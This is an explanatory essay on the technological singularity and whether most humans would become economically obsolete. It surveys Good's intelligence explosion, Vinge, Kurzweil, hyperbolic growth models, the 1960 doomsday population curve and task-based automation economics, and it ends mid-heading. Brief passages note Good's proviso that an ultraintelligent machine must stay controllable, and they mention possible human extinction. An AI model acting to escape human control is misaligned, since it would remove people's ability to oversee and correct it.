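# The technological singularity and the claim that most humans would become obsolete

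## What do "singularity" and "obsolete" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change makes existing models of the future fail, usually because machines more intelligent than people have started to drive the change. It is often paired with the claim that most humans would then become obsolete, meaning that production would no longer need their work. The idea of the singularity comes from mathematicians, science fiction writers and AI researchers, while what happens to workers when machines improve is mainly a question for economics.

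Neither word has one agreed meaning. Writers have used "singularity" for a point beyond which forecasting fails, for a process in which machines design better machines, for steady acceleration in technology, and for a growth curve that reaches infinity. "Obsolete" can mean that a machine is able to do a person's work, that it can do the work for less money, or that it does so much of the work that nobody would notice if the person stopped, and one of these can be true without the others.

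### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did early work on computing, died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), his friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not put the sentence in quotation marks, so the wording is a summary, although later writers have treated it as von Neumann's own statement. The passage contains nothing about intelligent machines. It follows a remark Ulam does quote, that humanity's interests might change and its present curiosity about science might cease.

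The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that proviso. Good also expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable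 way" (quoted on organism.earth), so he linked superhuman machines to the failure of prediction from the start.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for machine intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only in the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be compared across systems. A critic could reject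 this assumption on the grounds that a machine could be far better than people at proving theorems and far worse at running a nursery school, with no common scale for the two.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, applied Ulam's word to Good's idea. The first quotation under *Singularity* in an online historical dictionary of science fiction is from a column Vinge wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The column compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because people could see into neither. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave what became the standard definition, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

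Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why he expected a break. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can run what-if experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such experiments much faster still would be as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. The paper listed several ways to get there, including computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close interfaces between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, whatever its source. Without it, ordinary progress would leave only "a glut of technical riches" that people would never properly absorb. Vinge thought von Neumann probably had only ordinary progress in mind.

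The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a wide readership with the book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies the tools for the next. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. At the rate of progress in 2000, all the progress of the twentieth century would then have taken about twenty years, and that of the twenty-first would take about 20,000 years. Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Vinge had left open whether humans would take part.

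### Four meanings of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted these uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

The core claim of Kurzweil's accelerating change school is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, change follows such smooth curves that people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. In its strong version, the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could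 predict its moves would have to play at its level. This second meaning can be called a break in expectations, because it depends on forecasts failing and not on any particular speed of growth.

The intelligence explosion school descends from Good. Its core claim is the feedback loop, in which each machine designs a better one. Its strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, just as each fission in a growing nuclear chain reaction sets off, on average, more than one other. Good's argument does not establish this stronger claim. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next manages 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever gets more than about 21 percent ahead of the first.

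Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts two of the strong claims. Under the strong event horizon claim, no one can forecast what happens after that arrival, and under the strong explosion claim, progress after it runs much faster than the old trend.

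A fourth meaning, from mathematics, is a growth curve that reaches infinity. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, where y passes every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. The solution of a growth equation has a finite-time singularity if it passes every finite limit as it approaches a definite date. In a thought experiment Chalmers describes, computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

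Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. Its percentage rate is constant, so each doubling takes equally long. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called explosive, and even explosive growth can remain finite at every date. Kurzweil claims that computing grows explosively, at a rate that itself grows exponentially, but he explicitly says that the rates stay finite and that the curve has no mathematical rupture. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings, but argues that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before they reach those limits. In a literature review, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Sandberg complained that the name had led critics to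 assume that every singularity is a mathematical one and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

Sandberg counted nine meanings, some very different from the rest. One defines the singularity as the moment when technology grows fastest, just before its growth starts to slow. Yudkowsky had already objected to that definition because nothing follows from it.

The four main meanings describe things that need not happen together. Superhuman machines could arrive without any acceleration, as in a simple model that Sandberg calls a linear takeover, where human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If human intelligence is 100, and machines start at 10 and gain 3 points a year, they draw level after thirty years. The crossing would probably look sudden, because people are bad at telling levels of below-human ability apart, but the machines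 would still be improving at a constant rate. Acceleration is also possible without superhuman minds, and this is what Vinge took von Neumann to be describing. Chalmers treats an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion as logically independent, since machines could get cleverer without getting faster, or the reverse.

A feedback loop does not have to be abrupt. *What are the differences between a singularity*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely and expects it to start slowly. It adds that a sudden jump in ability does not require machines to improve themselves, because human researchers might produce one through ordinary work. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, separates feedback loops by what AI must improve. A software explosion needs only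 AI-driven improvements in software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to drive chip production as well. The delays in these loops differ greatly because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

These distinctions affect how to interpret recent statements. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Altman also described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description is close to Kurzweil's meaning, and it could be true even if forecasts still work fairly well.

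### Tasks, jobs and the labour share

Vinge also discussed work in his 1993 paper, but he treated the loss of it as a symptom of the approaching singularity, not a result. He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" and truly productive work to become the domain of a steadily smaller elite, and he wrote that old predictions of true technological unemployment were at last coming true. Good's phrase about the last invention concerns only the need for human inventors, and leaves open whether anyone would still need human nurses or plumbers.

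A task is one type of work, such as reviewing a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. A lawyer, for example, reviews contracts, interviews clients and argues in court. Automation happens when a machine takes over a task that people used to do, so a machine that reviews contracts automates one part of the lawyer's job. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. If a country earns £100 and £60 of it is pay, the labour share is 60 percent, and the other £40 goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. It limits how much work AI can do, just as the number of workers limits how much work people can do, because even a program that can do any job needs chips and electricity for every copy that is working.

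### Six senses of "obsolete"

With those terms, the claim that human labour would become obsolete splits into at least six conditions:

- Full automation: machines can perform every task that anyone pays people to do.
- Cheaper machines: machines perform every one of those tasks for less than people now charge.
- Pay below subsistence: a full week's work earns less than it costs to stay alive for a week.
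- Vanishing labour share: the part of national income that goes to people for their work approaches zero.
- Dispensable labour: total output would barely change if everybody stopped working.
- Lost standing: people lose political power or social respect because nobody depends on their work.

Dispensable labour is closest to the literal meaning of "obsolete" and is the strict sense of "labour obsolescence". The other conditions are looser senses, and few of them imply one another.

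If machines do every task for less than people charge, then by definition they can do every task. The reverse doesn't follow, because a machine may be able to do a task but cost more than a person. A program that needs £500 worth of compute to review a contract is no threat to a lawyer who does it equally well for £200.

Full automation does not by itself make labour dispensable, since there may be too few machines. Suppose an AI could do every job as well as a person, but there was only enough compute to run a hundred million copies of it, and three billion people were at work. If those people stopped working, output would collapse. Even cheap machines make labour dispensable only when there are enough of them to take over all the work at once. Labour could also become dispensable before automation was complete. If machines did everything except hand embroidery, and people could do without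 embroidery at little loss, the last embroiderers could stop work and total output would hardly change.

Cheaper machines put a ceiling on pay. If a machine does a day's bookkeeping for £40, an employer who cares only about the books will pay a human bookkeeper no more than £40 a day. Whether £40 is enough to live on depends on the price of food and housing, which the same machines may have lowered. Pay can also fall below subsistence without machines, as when a failed harvest doubles the price of bread.

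The labour share is the measure most easily confused with pay. The two are linked by a simple identity:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

In an economy with output of £100,000 per worker and a labour share of 60 percent, average pay is £60,000. If output per worker rises a thousandfold, to £100 million, while pay only doubles, to £120,000, the labour share falls to 0.12 percent, almost zero, even though workers earn twice as much. A falling share lowers pay only when output per worker grows too slowly to make up for it. Workers can also receive a large share of income and still be poor. If a hundred farmers produce a hundred loaves a day, and each needs one loaf but earns four-fifths of one, they receive 80 percent of all income and go hungry.

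Dispensable labour implies a small labour share under two common assumptions. The first is that employers pay every worker what the last one hired adds to output, and the second is that each extra worker adds no more than the one before. Suppose output is 1,000 units with ten workers and 990 with none. The workers add 1 unit each on average, so the last one hired adds at most 1. Each worker therefore earns at most 1 unit, and total wages are at most 10 units, or 1 percent of output. The implication does not hold where law or custom keeps people employed in work that adds nothing, for instance under a rule that a person must sit beside every machine.

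A tiny labour share does not show that labour is dispensable. Suppose an economy runs on one automated power station, which a qualified person has to start each morning. A thousand people are qualified and nobody minds doing it, so competition pushes the pay close to zero. The labour share is then near zero, but everything would stop if all thousand refused. Wages reflect the loss when one worker leaves, but whether labour is dispensable depends on what would be lost if all workers left together.

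Lost standing is the meaning of "obsolete" least tied to economics. Vinge repeats a remark by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide they no longer need citizens. That is a real possibility, but it does not follow from the economic conditions alone. Retired people in a democracy produce little for sale and still vote. Enslaved field workers had no political power, even though their owners' fortunes depended on the crops they grew.

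### What "most humans" adds

The claim that human labour would become obsolete concerns the total need for work, while the claim that most humans would become obsolete concerns how that need is spread across people. The second claim is easier to satisfy. If everyone could stop working without loss, most people could too, but the reverse does not hold. In a town of a thousand workers, ten might do tasks that no machine can do while the other 990 add nothing to output. Most of the workers would then be obsolete, but human labour would still be needed because output would collapse without the ten. Labour's share of income might even stay high if the ten were scarce enough to earn 40 percent of the town's income between them. We therefore cannot tell from a national labour share alone whether most workers are still needed.

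The power station example has a similar but stranger result. Any 999 of the thousand qualified people could leave without loss, so nearly all of them are surplus, although nobody could say which ones. The group that "most humans" refers to also has to be specified. Children, retired people and those who care for their families without pay already live outside paid work, so the claim matters mainly for people who live on their wages.

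Vinge's claim about a shrinking elite is about most humans in this sense, and the elite need not be today's most talented people. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version of his 1993 paper, Vinge considered people who raise their own intelligence with computers and worried that this "creates a rather sinister elite". Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines also leaves no clear boundary between human work and machine work. The question of who becomes obsolete then applies only to people who do not enhance themselves, and Kurzweil accepts that they would eventually think too slowly to keep up.

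## Can anyone predict what follows a break in expectations?

If the singularity is a break in expectations, nobody can know what happens to human work after it. Anyone who holds that all forecasts fail therefore has to give up the claim that most humans would become obsolete, along with the reassuring claim that people will always find new jobs.

Vinge, who gave the singularity its standard definition, did not think that what followed would be totally unpredictable. He wrote that old models must be discarded, but he went on to guess what would replace them. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and thought the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about the strong sort. He expected that world to have plenty of uses for machines of about human ability, and he considered human extinction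 possible.

The claim that nobody can predict what follows a break in expectations could be limited to detailed forecasts. A beginner could not have predicted Deep Blue's moves, but could have predicted losing to it. Similarly, someone might know nothing about the inventions of 2060 and still be confident that machines will do the work. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess has one agreed goal and everyone knew that Deep Blue's moves served it. Whether anyone needs human workers after a singularity depends on the goals of the machines or their owners and on how many machines there are, and a break in expectations could make both unpredictable. It is safer to predict that machines will be able to do every job, but such full automation doesn't by itself make human labour dispensable.

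Another reply is that some constraints survive any break. Physics still limits what machines can do, and scarce chips and energy still have to be divided among competing uses. Vinge himself relied on competition when he argued that governments could not stop the singularity, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, built a forecast on scarcity. In his account, technology determines how much investment people want to make and human nature determines how much they are willing to save. Growth is slow while human impatience limits investment, and fast once the only limit is the world's total wealth. Hanson thought historical trends pointed to a switch in roughly another century and a half. Such a forecast doesn't require knowing what a superhuman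 mind would think. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, also doubts that greater intelligence would remove ordinary limits. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone could quickly solve every technical problem.

Constraints narrow the range of futures, but they don't settle what happens to workers. If compute is scarce, leaving people idle is wasteful, which favours keeping them employed. Competition can work against continued employment, because a firm that keeps expensive workers loses business to one that replaces them. The outcome depends on how many machines there are and how much they cost, and we can't derive either figure in advance from physics or economics.

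The cleanest reply to the contradiction is that the obsolescence would come before the singularity. Vinge saw technological unemployment as a symptom of the approach to the singularity. If most people's work loses its use at that stage, the forecast covers a period when existing models still function, so the contradiction disappears and present-day data can test the forecast. But then the singularity cannot be the cause of the obsolescence, because it comes later. The forecast also ends at the break, so a person who accepts the break cannot assume that workers who lost their jobs before it would still be without work afterwards.

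### An equation that reaches infinity

The mathematical version of the singularity makes the problem more precise. Let Y be the size of an economy or a population, and suppose that it grows according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which Y increases, a is a positive constant, and e measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, aY^e. Growth is exponential when e is zero and explosive when e is above zero. With e = 1, every doubling of Y doubles the growth rate.

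If Y starts at Y₀ and its initial growth rate is g, the solution is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − e × g × t)^(1/e)

The bracket shrinks as time passes and reaches zero when t = 1/(e × g). At that moment Y is infinite.

If an economy grows by 2 percent a year at the start and e = 1, its output becomes infinite after 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years. Output is twice its starting level after 25 years, five times after 40 and fifty times after 49, when it is growing at 100 percent a year. An economy growing at a constant 2 percent would multiply its output by only about 2.7 over the whole 50 years. After ten years, though, the first economy has grown by 25 percent and the second by 22 percent, a gap that ordinary errors in the statistics could hide.

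If e is smaller, the same economy still reaches infinity, but later. With e = 0.1, it takes 500 years. The economist Robert Solow found such models hard to believe. He saw a big difference between a quantity eventually passing every limit and having it "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". David Roodman quotes the remark in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

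No real economy becomes infinite, so an infinite result shows that the equation has stopped applying. In the example above, each doubling takes half the remaining time. With a year to go, the next doubling takes six months, and with a day to go it takes twelve hours, which is too short to build a power station. The equation leaves out construction delays, which hardly matter when output takes decades to double but limit growth when it has to double overnight. Roodman makes a similar point about innovations, which take time to spread. A simulation that advances in fixed time steps produces enormous numbers but never an infinite one. He also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret such singularities as signs of "an important transition or change of regime".

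The equation must therefore fail by that date, and it may fail much earlier. Growth could then level off, continue at some very high rate or collapse, and the equation cannot be used to predict which. Forecasters have the same problem with what follows Vinge's break in expectations.

### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) used a famous equation of this kind. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

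Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people may be different because they can communicate. People can form coalitions until they act almost like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population might overcome its difficulties better and grow faster. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

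population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

"Years left" counts down to 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. This is the growth equation above with e very close to 1.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. It is less clear how seriously the authors took the rest of the prediction. They defended their mathematics when critics called it "ridiculous", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster never expected the infinity and was instead interested in how a population might regulate itself. The original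 paper mostly supports Rocha, since it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family to just over two children.

The curve predicted world population well for about thirty years. In an essay covered by Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall wrote that it beat conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, found that population was still ahead of the curve's prediction in 1994, about halfway to the doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern says the curve began to lose accuracy around 1993. A month before the doomsday date, the formula gave about two trillion people. The actual population was around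 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

The trend had broken long before the break was visible in the population totals. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 by Roodman's figures, or at about 2.3 percent in 1963 according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. Growth on the fitted curve was only 1.7 percent in 1968, so the actual population was building up a lead. But growth on the curve kept rising, to about 2.9 percent by 1993, while actual growth fell, and the lead ran out after roughly a quarter of a century. Throughout that time the totals matched the curve well, although the acceleration had already ended.

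Growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists better access to contraception, more education and employment for women, and the move to cities among the causes. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes the same change in economic terms. For most of history, higher output led to a larger population, which then produced more output. Once people chose smaller families, higher output no longer led to more workers. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for a cut of about that size, and it happened without a peoplo-stat.

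Von Foerster and colleagues' test of their own method shows how an extrapolation can look more reliable than it is. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The estimates converged on a date that depended on families continuing to behave as before. The margin of five and a half years measures only the uncertainty if the equation is right. Birchenall illustrates the same mistake with an observer in 200 BCE who extends the trends of the Neolithic period and concludes that population will reach today's size by the year 1000.

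### Roodman's fit to twelve thousand years of output

Population stopped following the curve, but the economy kept growing as people became richer, so Roodman fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The model includes random shocks, so that a plague or a war also affects later growth. Roodman hoped the shocks would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable. In simulations starting from 2019, however, the median year in which the economy became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, and the chance that it never would was practically zero.

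Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted each figure from the data before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, while the four figures since 1990 were low compared with those paths. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. The run of high results suggests that the industrial revolution was more than chance variation around a longer trend. The later run of low results suggests that something has changed again.

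In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman puts the exponent e at about 0.55. By a rough calculation that ignores random shocks, an economy with that exponent that is due to become infinite in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7 percent a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's list of doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth* also shows growth slowing. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years and the next took 600. The times kept falling until a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, but the next one took 20 years.

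Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found most of the evidence for growth before modern times extremely unreliable. One widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off change explains the evidence at least as well as a trend going back to the first farmers. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether e equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman also accepted that growth may speed up in separate episodes, and that those episodes may all be over.

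This fits a wider pattern. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society often differ less over the technology than over how they understand the history of technological change. Better statistics are unlikely to settle the matter for 5000 BCE, because hardly anyone kept records then.

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a firm prediction. When he added natural resources to a related model, the growing economy used them up and output crashed. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the steady growth of the last century suggests. He forecasts that a break may come, but says very little about what would follow it.

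### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's work on economic history goes further and describes the other side of the break. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, treats the past two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. The version of the model that he prefers has these periods:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
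|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson assumes that breaks resemble each other, so someone who cannot foresee the technology might still estimate the new growth rate. If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as earlier ones did, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Growth in each mode is exponential, so the method doesn't need an equation that reaches infinity.

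The method's predicted dates are much less reliable than its predicted growth rates. Assuming that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also checked what the method would have predicted from data up to 1900. His preferred model gave almost the right doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but was forty years out on when industry would become dominant. As a result, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. A simpler model that he likes less predicted 35-fold growth.

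In his preferred model, the world is partway through a slow change to an economy that doubles every 6.3 years, but output took 19 years to double after 2000. This does not refute the model, because the transition could be that slow, but there is no sign yet of the faster growth. The whole forecast also depends on two economic transitions and a comparison with the evolution of animal brains.

Even if Hanson is right about growth, people would not necessarily become obsolete. After the change to farming, people did the farming, and after the change to industry, they worked in factories and offices. Someone who expects the next break to resemble those two should expect people to keep working. To predict obsolescence, a forecaster has to argue that the next break will be different in this respect. The growth record cannot show that, so the argument has to rest on a claim about what machines can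 do. Hanson mentions such a claim by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to become able to replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the raw computing power of a brain, in roughly the mid-2020s.

### How Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates have fared

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His dates look far less eccentric now that Altman and Clark both say that the singularity has begun. It may still be hard to judge whether he was right, because he gave no test for a machine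 that is better than people at some things and worse at others.

Vinge also expected that if no singularity was coming, improvements in computer hardware would begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. Chips were still improving in 2020, when Roodman wrote that the cost of keeping up the pace was rising.

Kurzweil has made many more predictions with specific dates. He expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. In 2010 he rated his own forecasts 86 percent accurate, although some independent estimates are much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Many people in the field now consider his dates for AI reasonable. His economic forecasts have been less accurate, and they matter more here because the claim that most humans would become obsolete is an economic one.

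*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a paper from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, compared some of Kurzweil's economic predictions with the record. In a January 2001 essay, he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that recessions would probably be "shallow and short lived". From 2002 to 2024, annual growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic. The recession that began about seven years after the essay was the deepest since the Great Depression. Kurzweil's claim about growth can be read as describing what the economy could do, not what it would do, but his prediction about recessions was wrong.

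In his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil admitted that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, when his theory implied that it should have risen. He argues that official output figures leave out most of the value of digital products because many are free. He cites an estimate that in 2015 Facebook's revenue added about $8 billion to American output, while the hours Americans spent on it were worth $230 billion at the minimum wage. Some of the missing value is surely real, but the larger figure treats every hour on Facebook as worth an hour's pay, when many users would otherwise have spent that time watching television. Radio was also free to listeners, so uncounted benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown much faster than they used to.

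FAI also worked out what a break in American growth would look like in the official figures. It fitted a textbook model to quarterly data from the end of 2020 and projected it to the end of 2027. Growth at an annual rate of 5 percent in a single quarter would be within the country's normal experience, while 10 percent would be far outside the model's 99 percent range. But a recovery from a war, an epidemic or a financial crisis could also produce a quarter like that.

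## How does automating tasks differ from making human labour obsolete?

Machines have taken over tasks for centuries without making human labour obsolete. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and offices employed rooms full of typists. Machines now do that work, and people earn their living in other ways.

Economists usually study automation with the task model, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this model to study computers in American workplaces. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in tasks that need judgement or persuasion. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built a version in which new tasks keep appearing while machines take over old ones.

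Automation can either reduce or increase the demand for workers. Suppose a legal case takes 40 hours of a lawyer's time, half of it spent reviewing contracts, and a town's 100 lawyers handle 100 cases a week. A machine that reviews contracts for almost nothing cuts each case to 20 hours and about half the cost, so more people can afford a lawyer. The town then needs 75 lawyers if demand rises to 150 cases a week, and 125 if it rises to 250. The machine may also create work, such as checking its summaries for errors.

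A job can therefore remain even when most of its tasks are automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating three-quarters of their tasks can raise their pay. A self-driving car does everything that passengers pay an Uber driver to do, so drivers' pay falls. Economists find the same difference between automating nearly all tasks and automating all of them when they apply the model to a whole economy.

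### Weak links and the last tasks

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive the result from a simple version of the task model. Output requires many equally important tasks. People can do all of them, while machines can do only a share b, at which a machine is as good as a worker. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is 0.5, output follows this rule:

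1 / output = the average, over all tasks, of 1 / (amount of that task)

The same rule applies to a journey with ten equal stages. A driver who completes nine of them instantly still has to drive the tenth, so the whole journey is only ten times as fast. A task that holds back the total in this way is a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) connects the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal leaked.

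Start with L workers and no machines. If the workers spread evenly over all the tasks, they produce an amount L of each, and output is also L. Now add unlimited machines. For the tasks that machines can do, 1 / (amount) falls to zero. The workers crowd into the remaining share of tasks, 1 − b, and produce L / (1 − b) of each. The average in the rule is then (1 − b) × (1 − b) / L, so

output = L / (1 − b)²

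Output can rise to at most 4 times its all-labour level if machines do half the tasks, and 100 times if they do 90 percent. These limits are the product of two factors of 1 / (1 − b), where b is the share of tasks automated. One factor arises because the automated tasks no longer limit output, and the other because workers move to the remaining tasks. If workers didn't move, the limits would be only 2 and 10 times.

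The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. With 90 percent of tasks automated, it falls from 100 times to about 27 times at an elasticity of 0.3, and there is no limit at an elasticity of 1 or more. An early draft of Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives some reasons to think the elasticity is low. Surveys of the research on how easily capital replaces labour typically find a median of about 0.5. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. This suggests that computers are probably a poor substitute for whatever is still scarce.

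The division of income changes abruptly when machines become able to do the last human task. Until then, if machines are unlimited, one more adds nothing to output, so machines earn nothing and the labour share is 100 percent, whether machines do half the tasks or 99.9 percent of them. Once machines can do every task, they are interchangeable with workers. Output is then the number of machines plus the number of workers, and the labour share is practically zero.

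The drop is less abrupt when the number of machines is large but limited. The table applies Trammell and Korinek's formula to an economy with 10,000 machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, as a multiple of the all-labour level | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99.99% |
| 90% | 99 | 99% |
| 99% | 5,050 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9,921 | 1% |
| 100% | 10,001 | 0.01% |

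Labour's share of income stays above 99 percent until machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and nearly all of the fall happens after that. When only about one task in 10,000 still needs a human, so few remain that some workers would do better to go back to tasks machines can do. They then compete directly with machines, so pay can collapse shortly before automation is complete.

Even in the row where labour earns 1 percent of income, output would drop to zero if everyone stopped working, because the rule requires every task to be done. In real economies, people could give up some tasks, such as hand embroidery, with little loss. The weak-link result therefore protects workers only if the last tasks that machines cannot do are essential.

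### Why progress on tasks is a poor gauge

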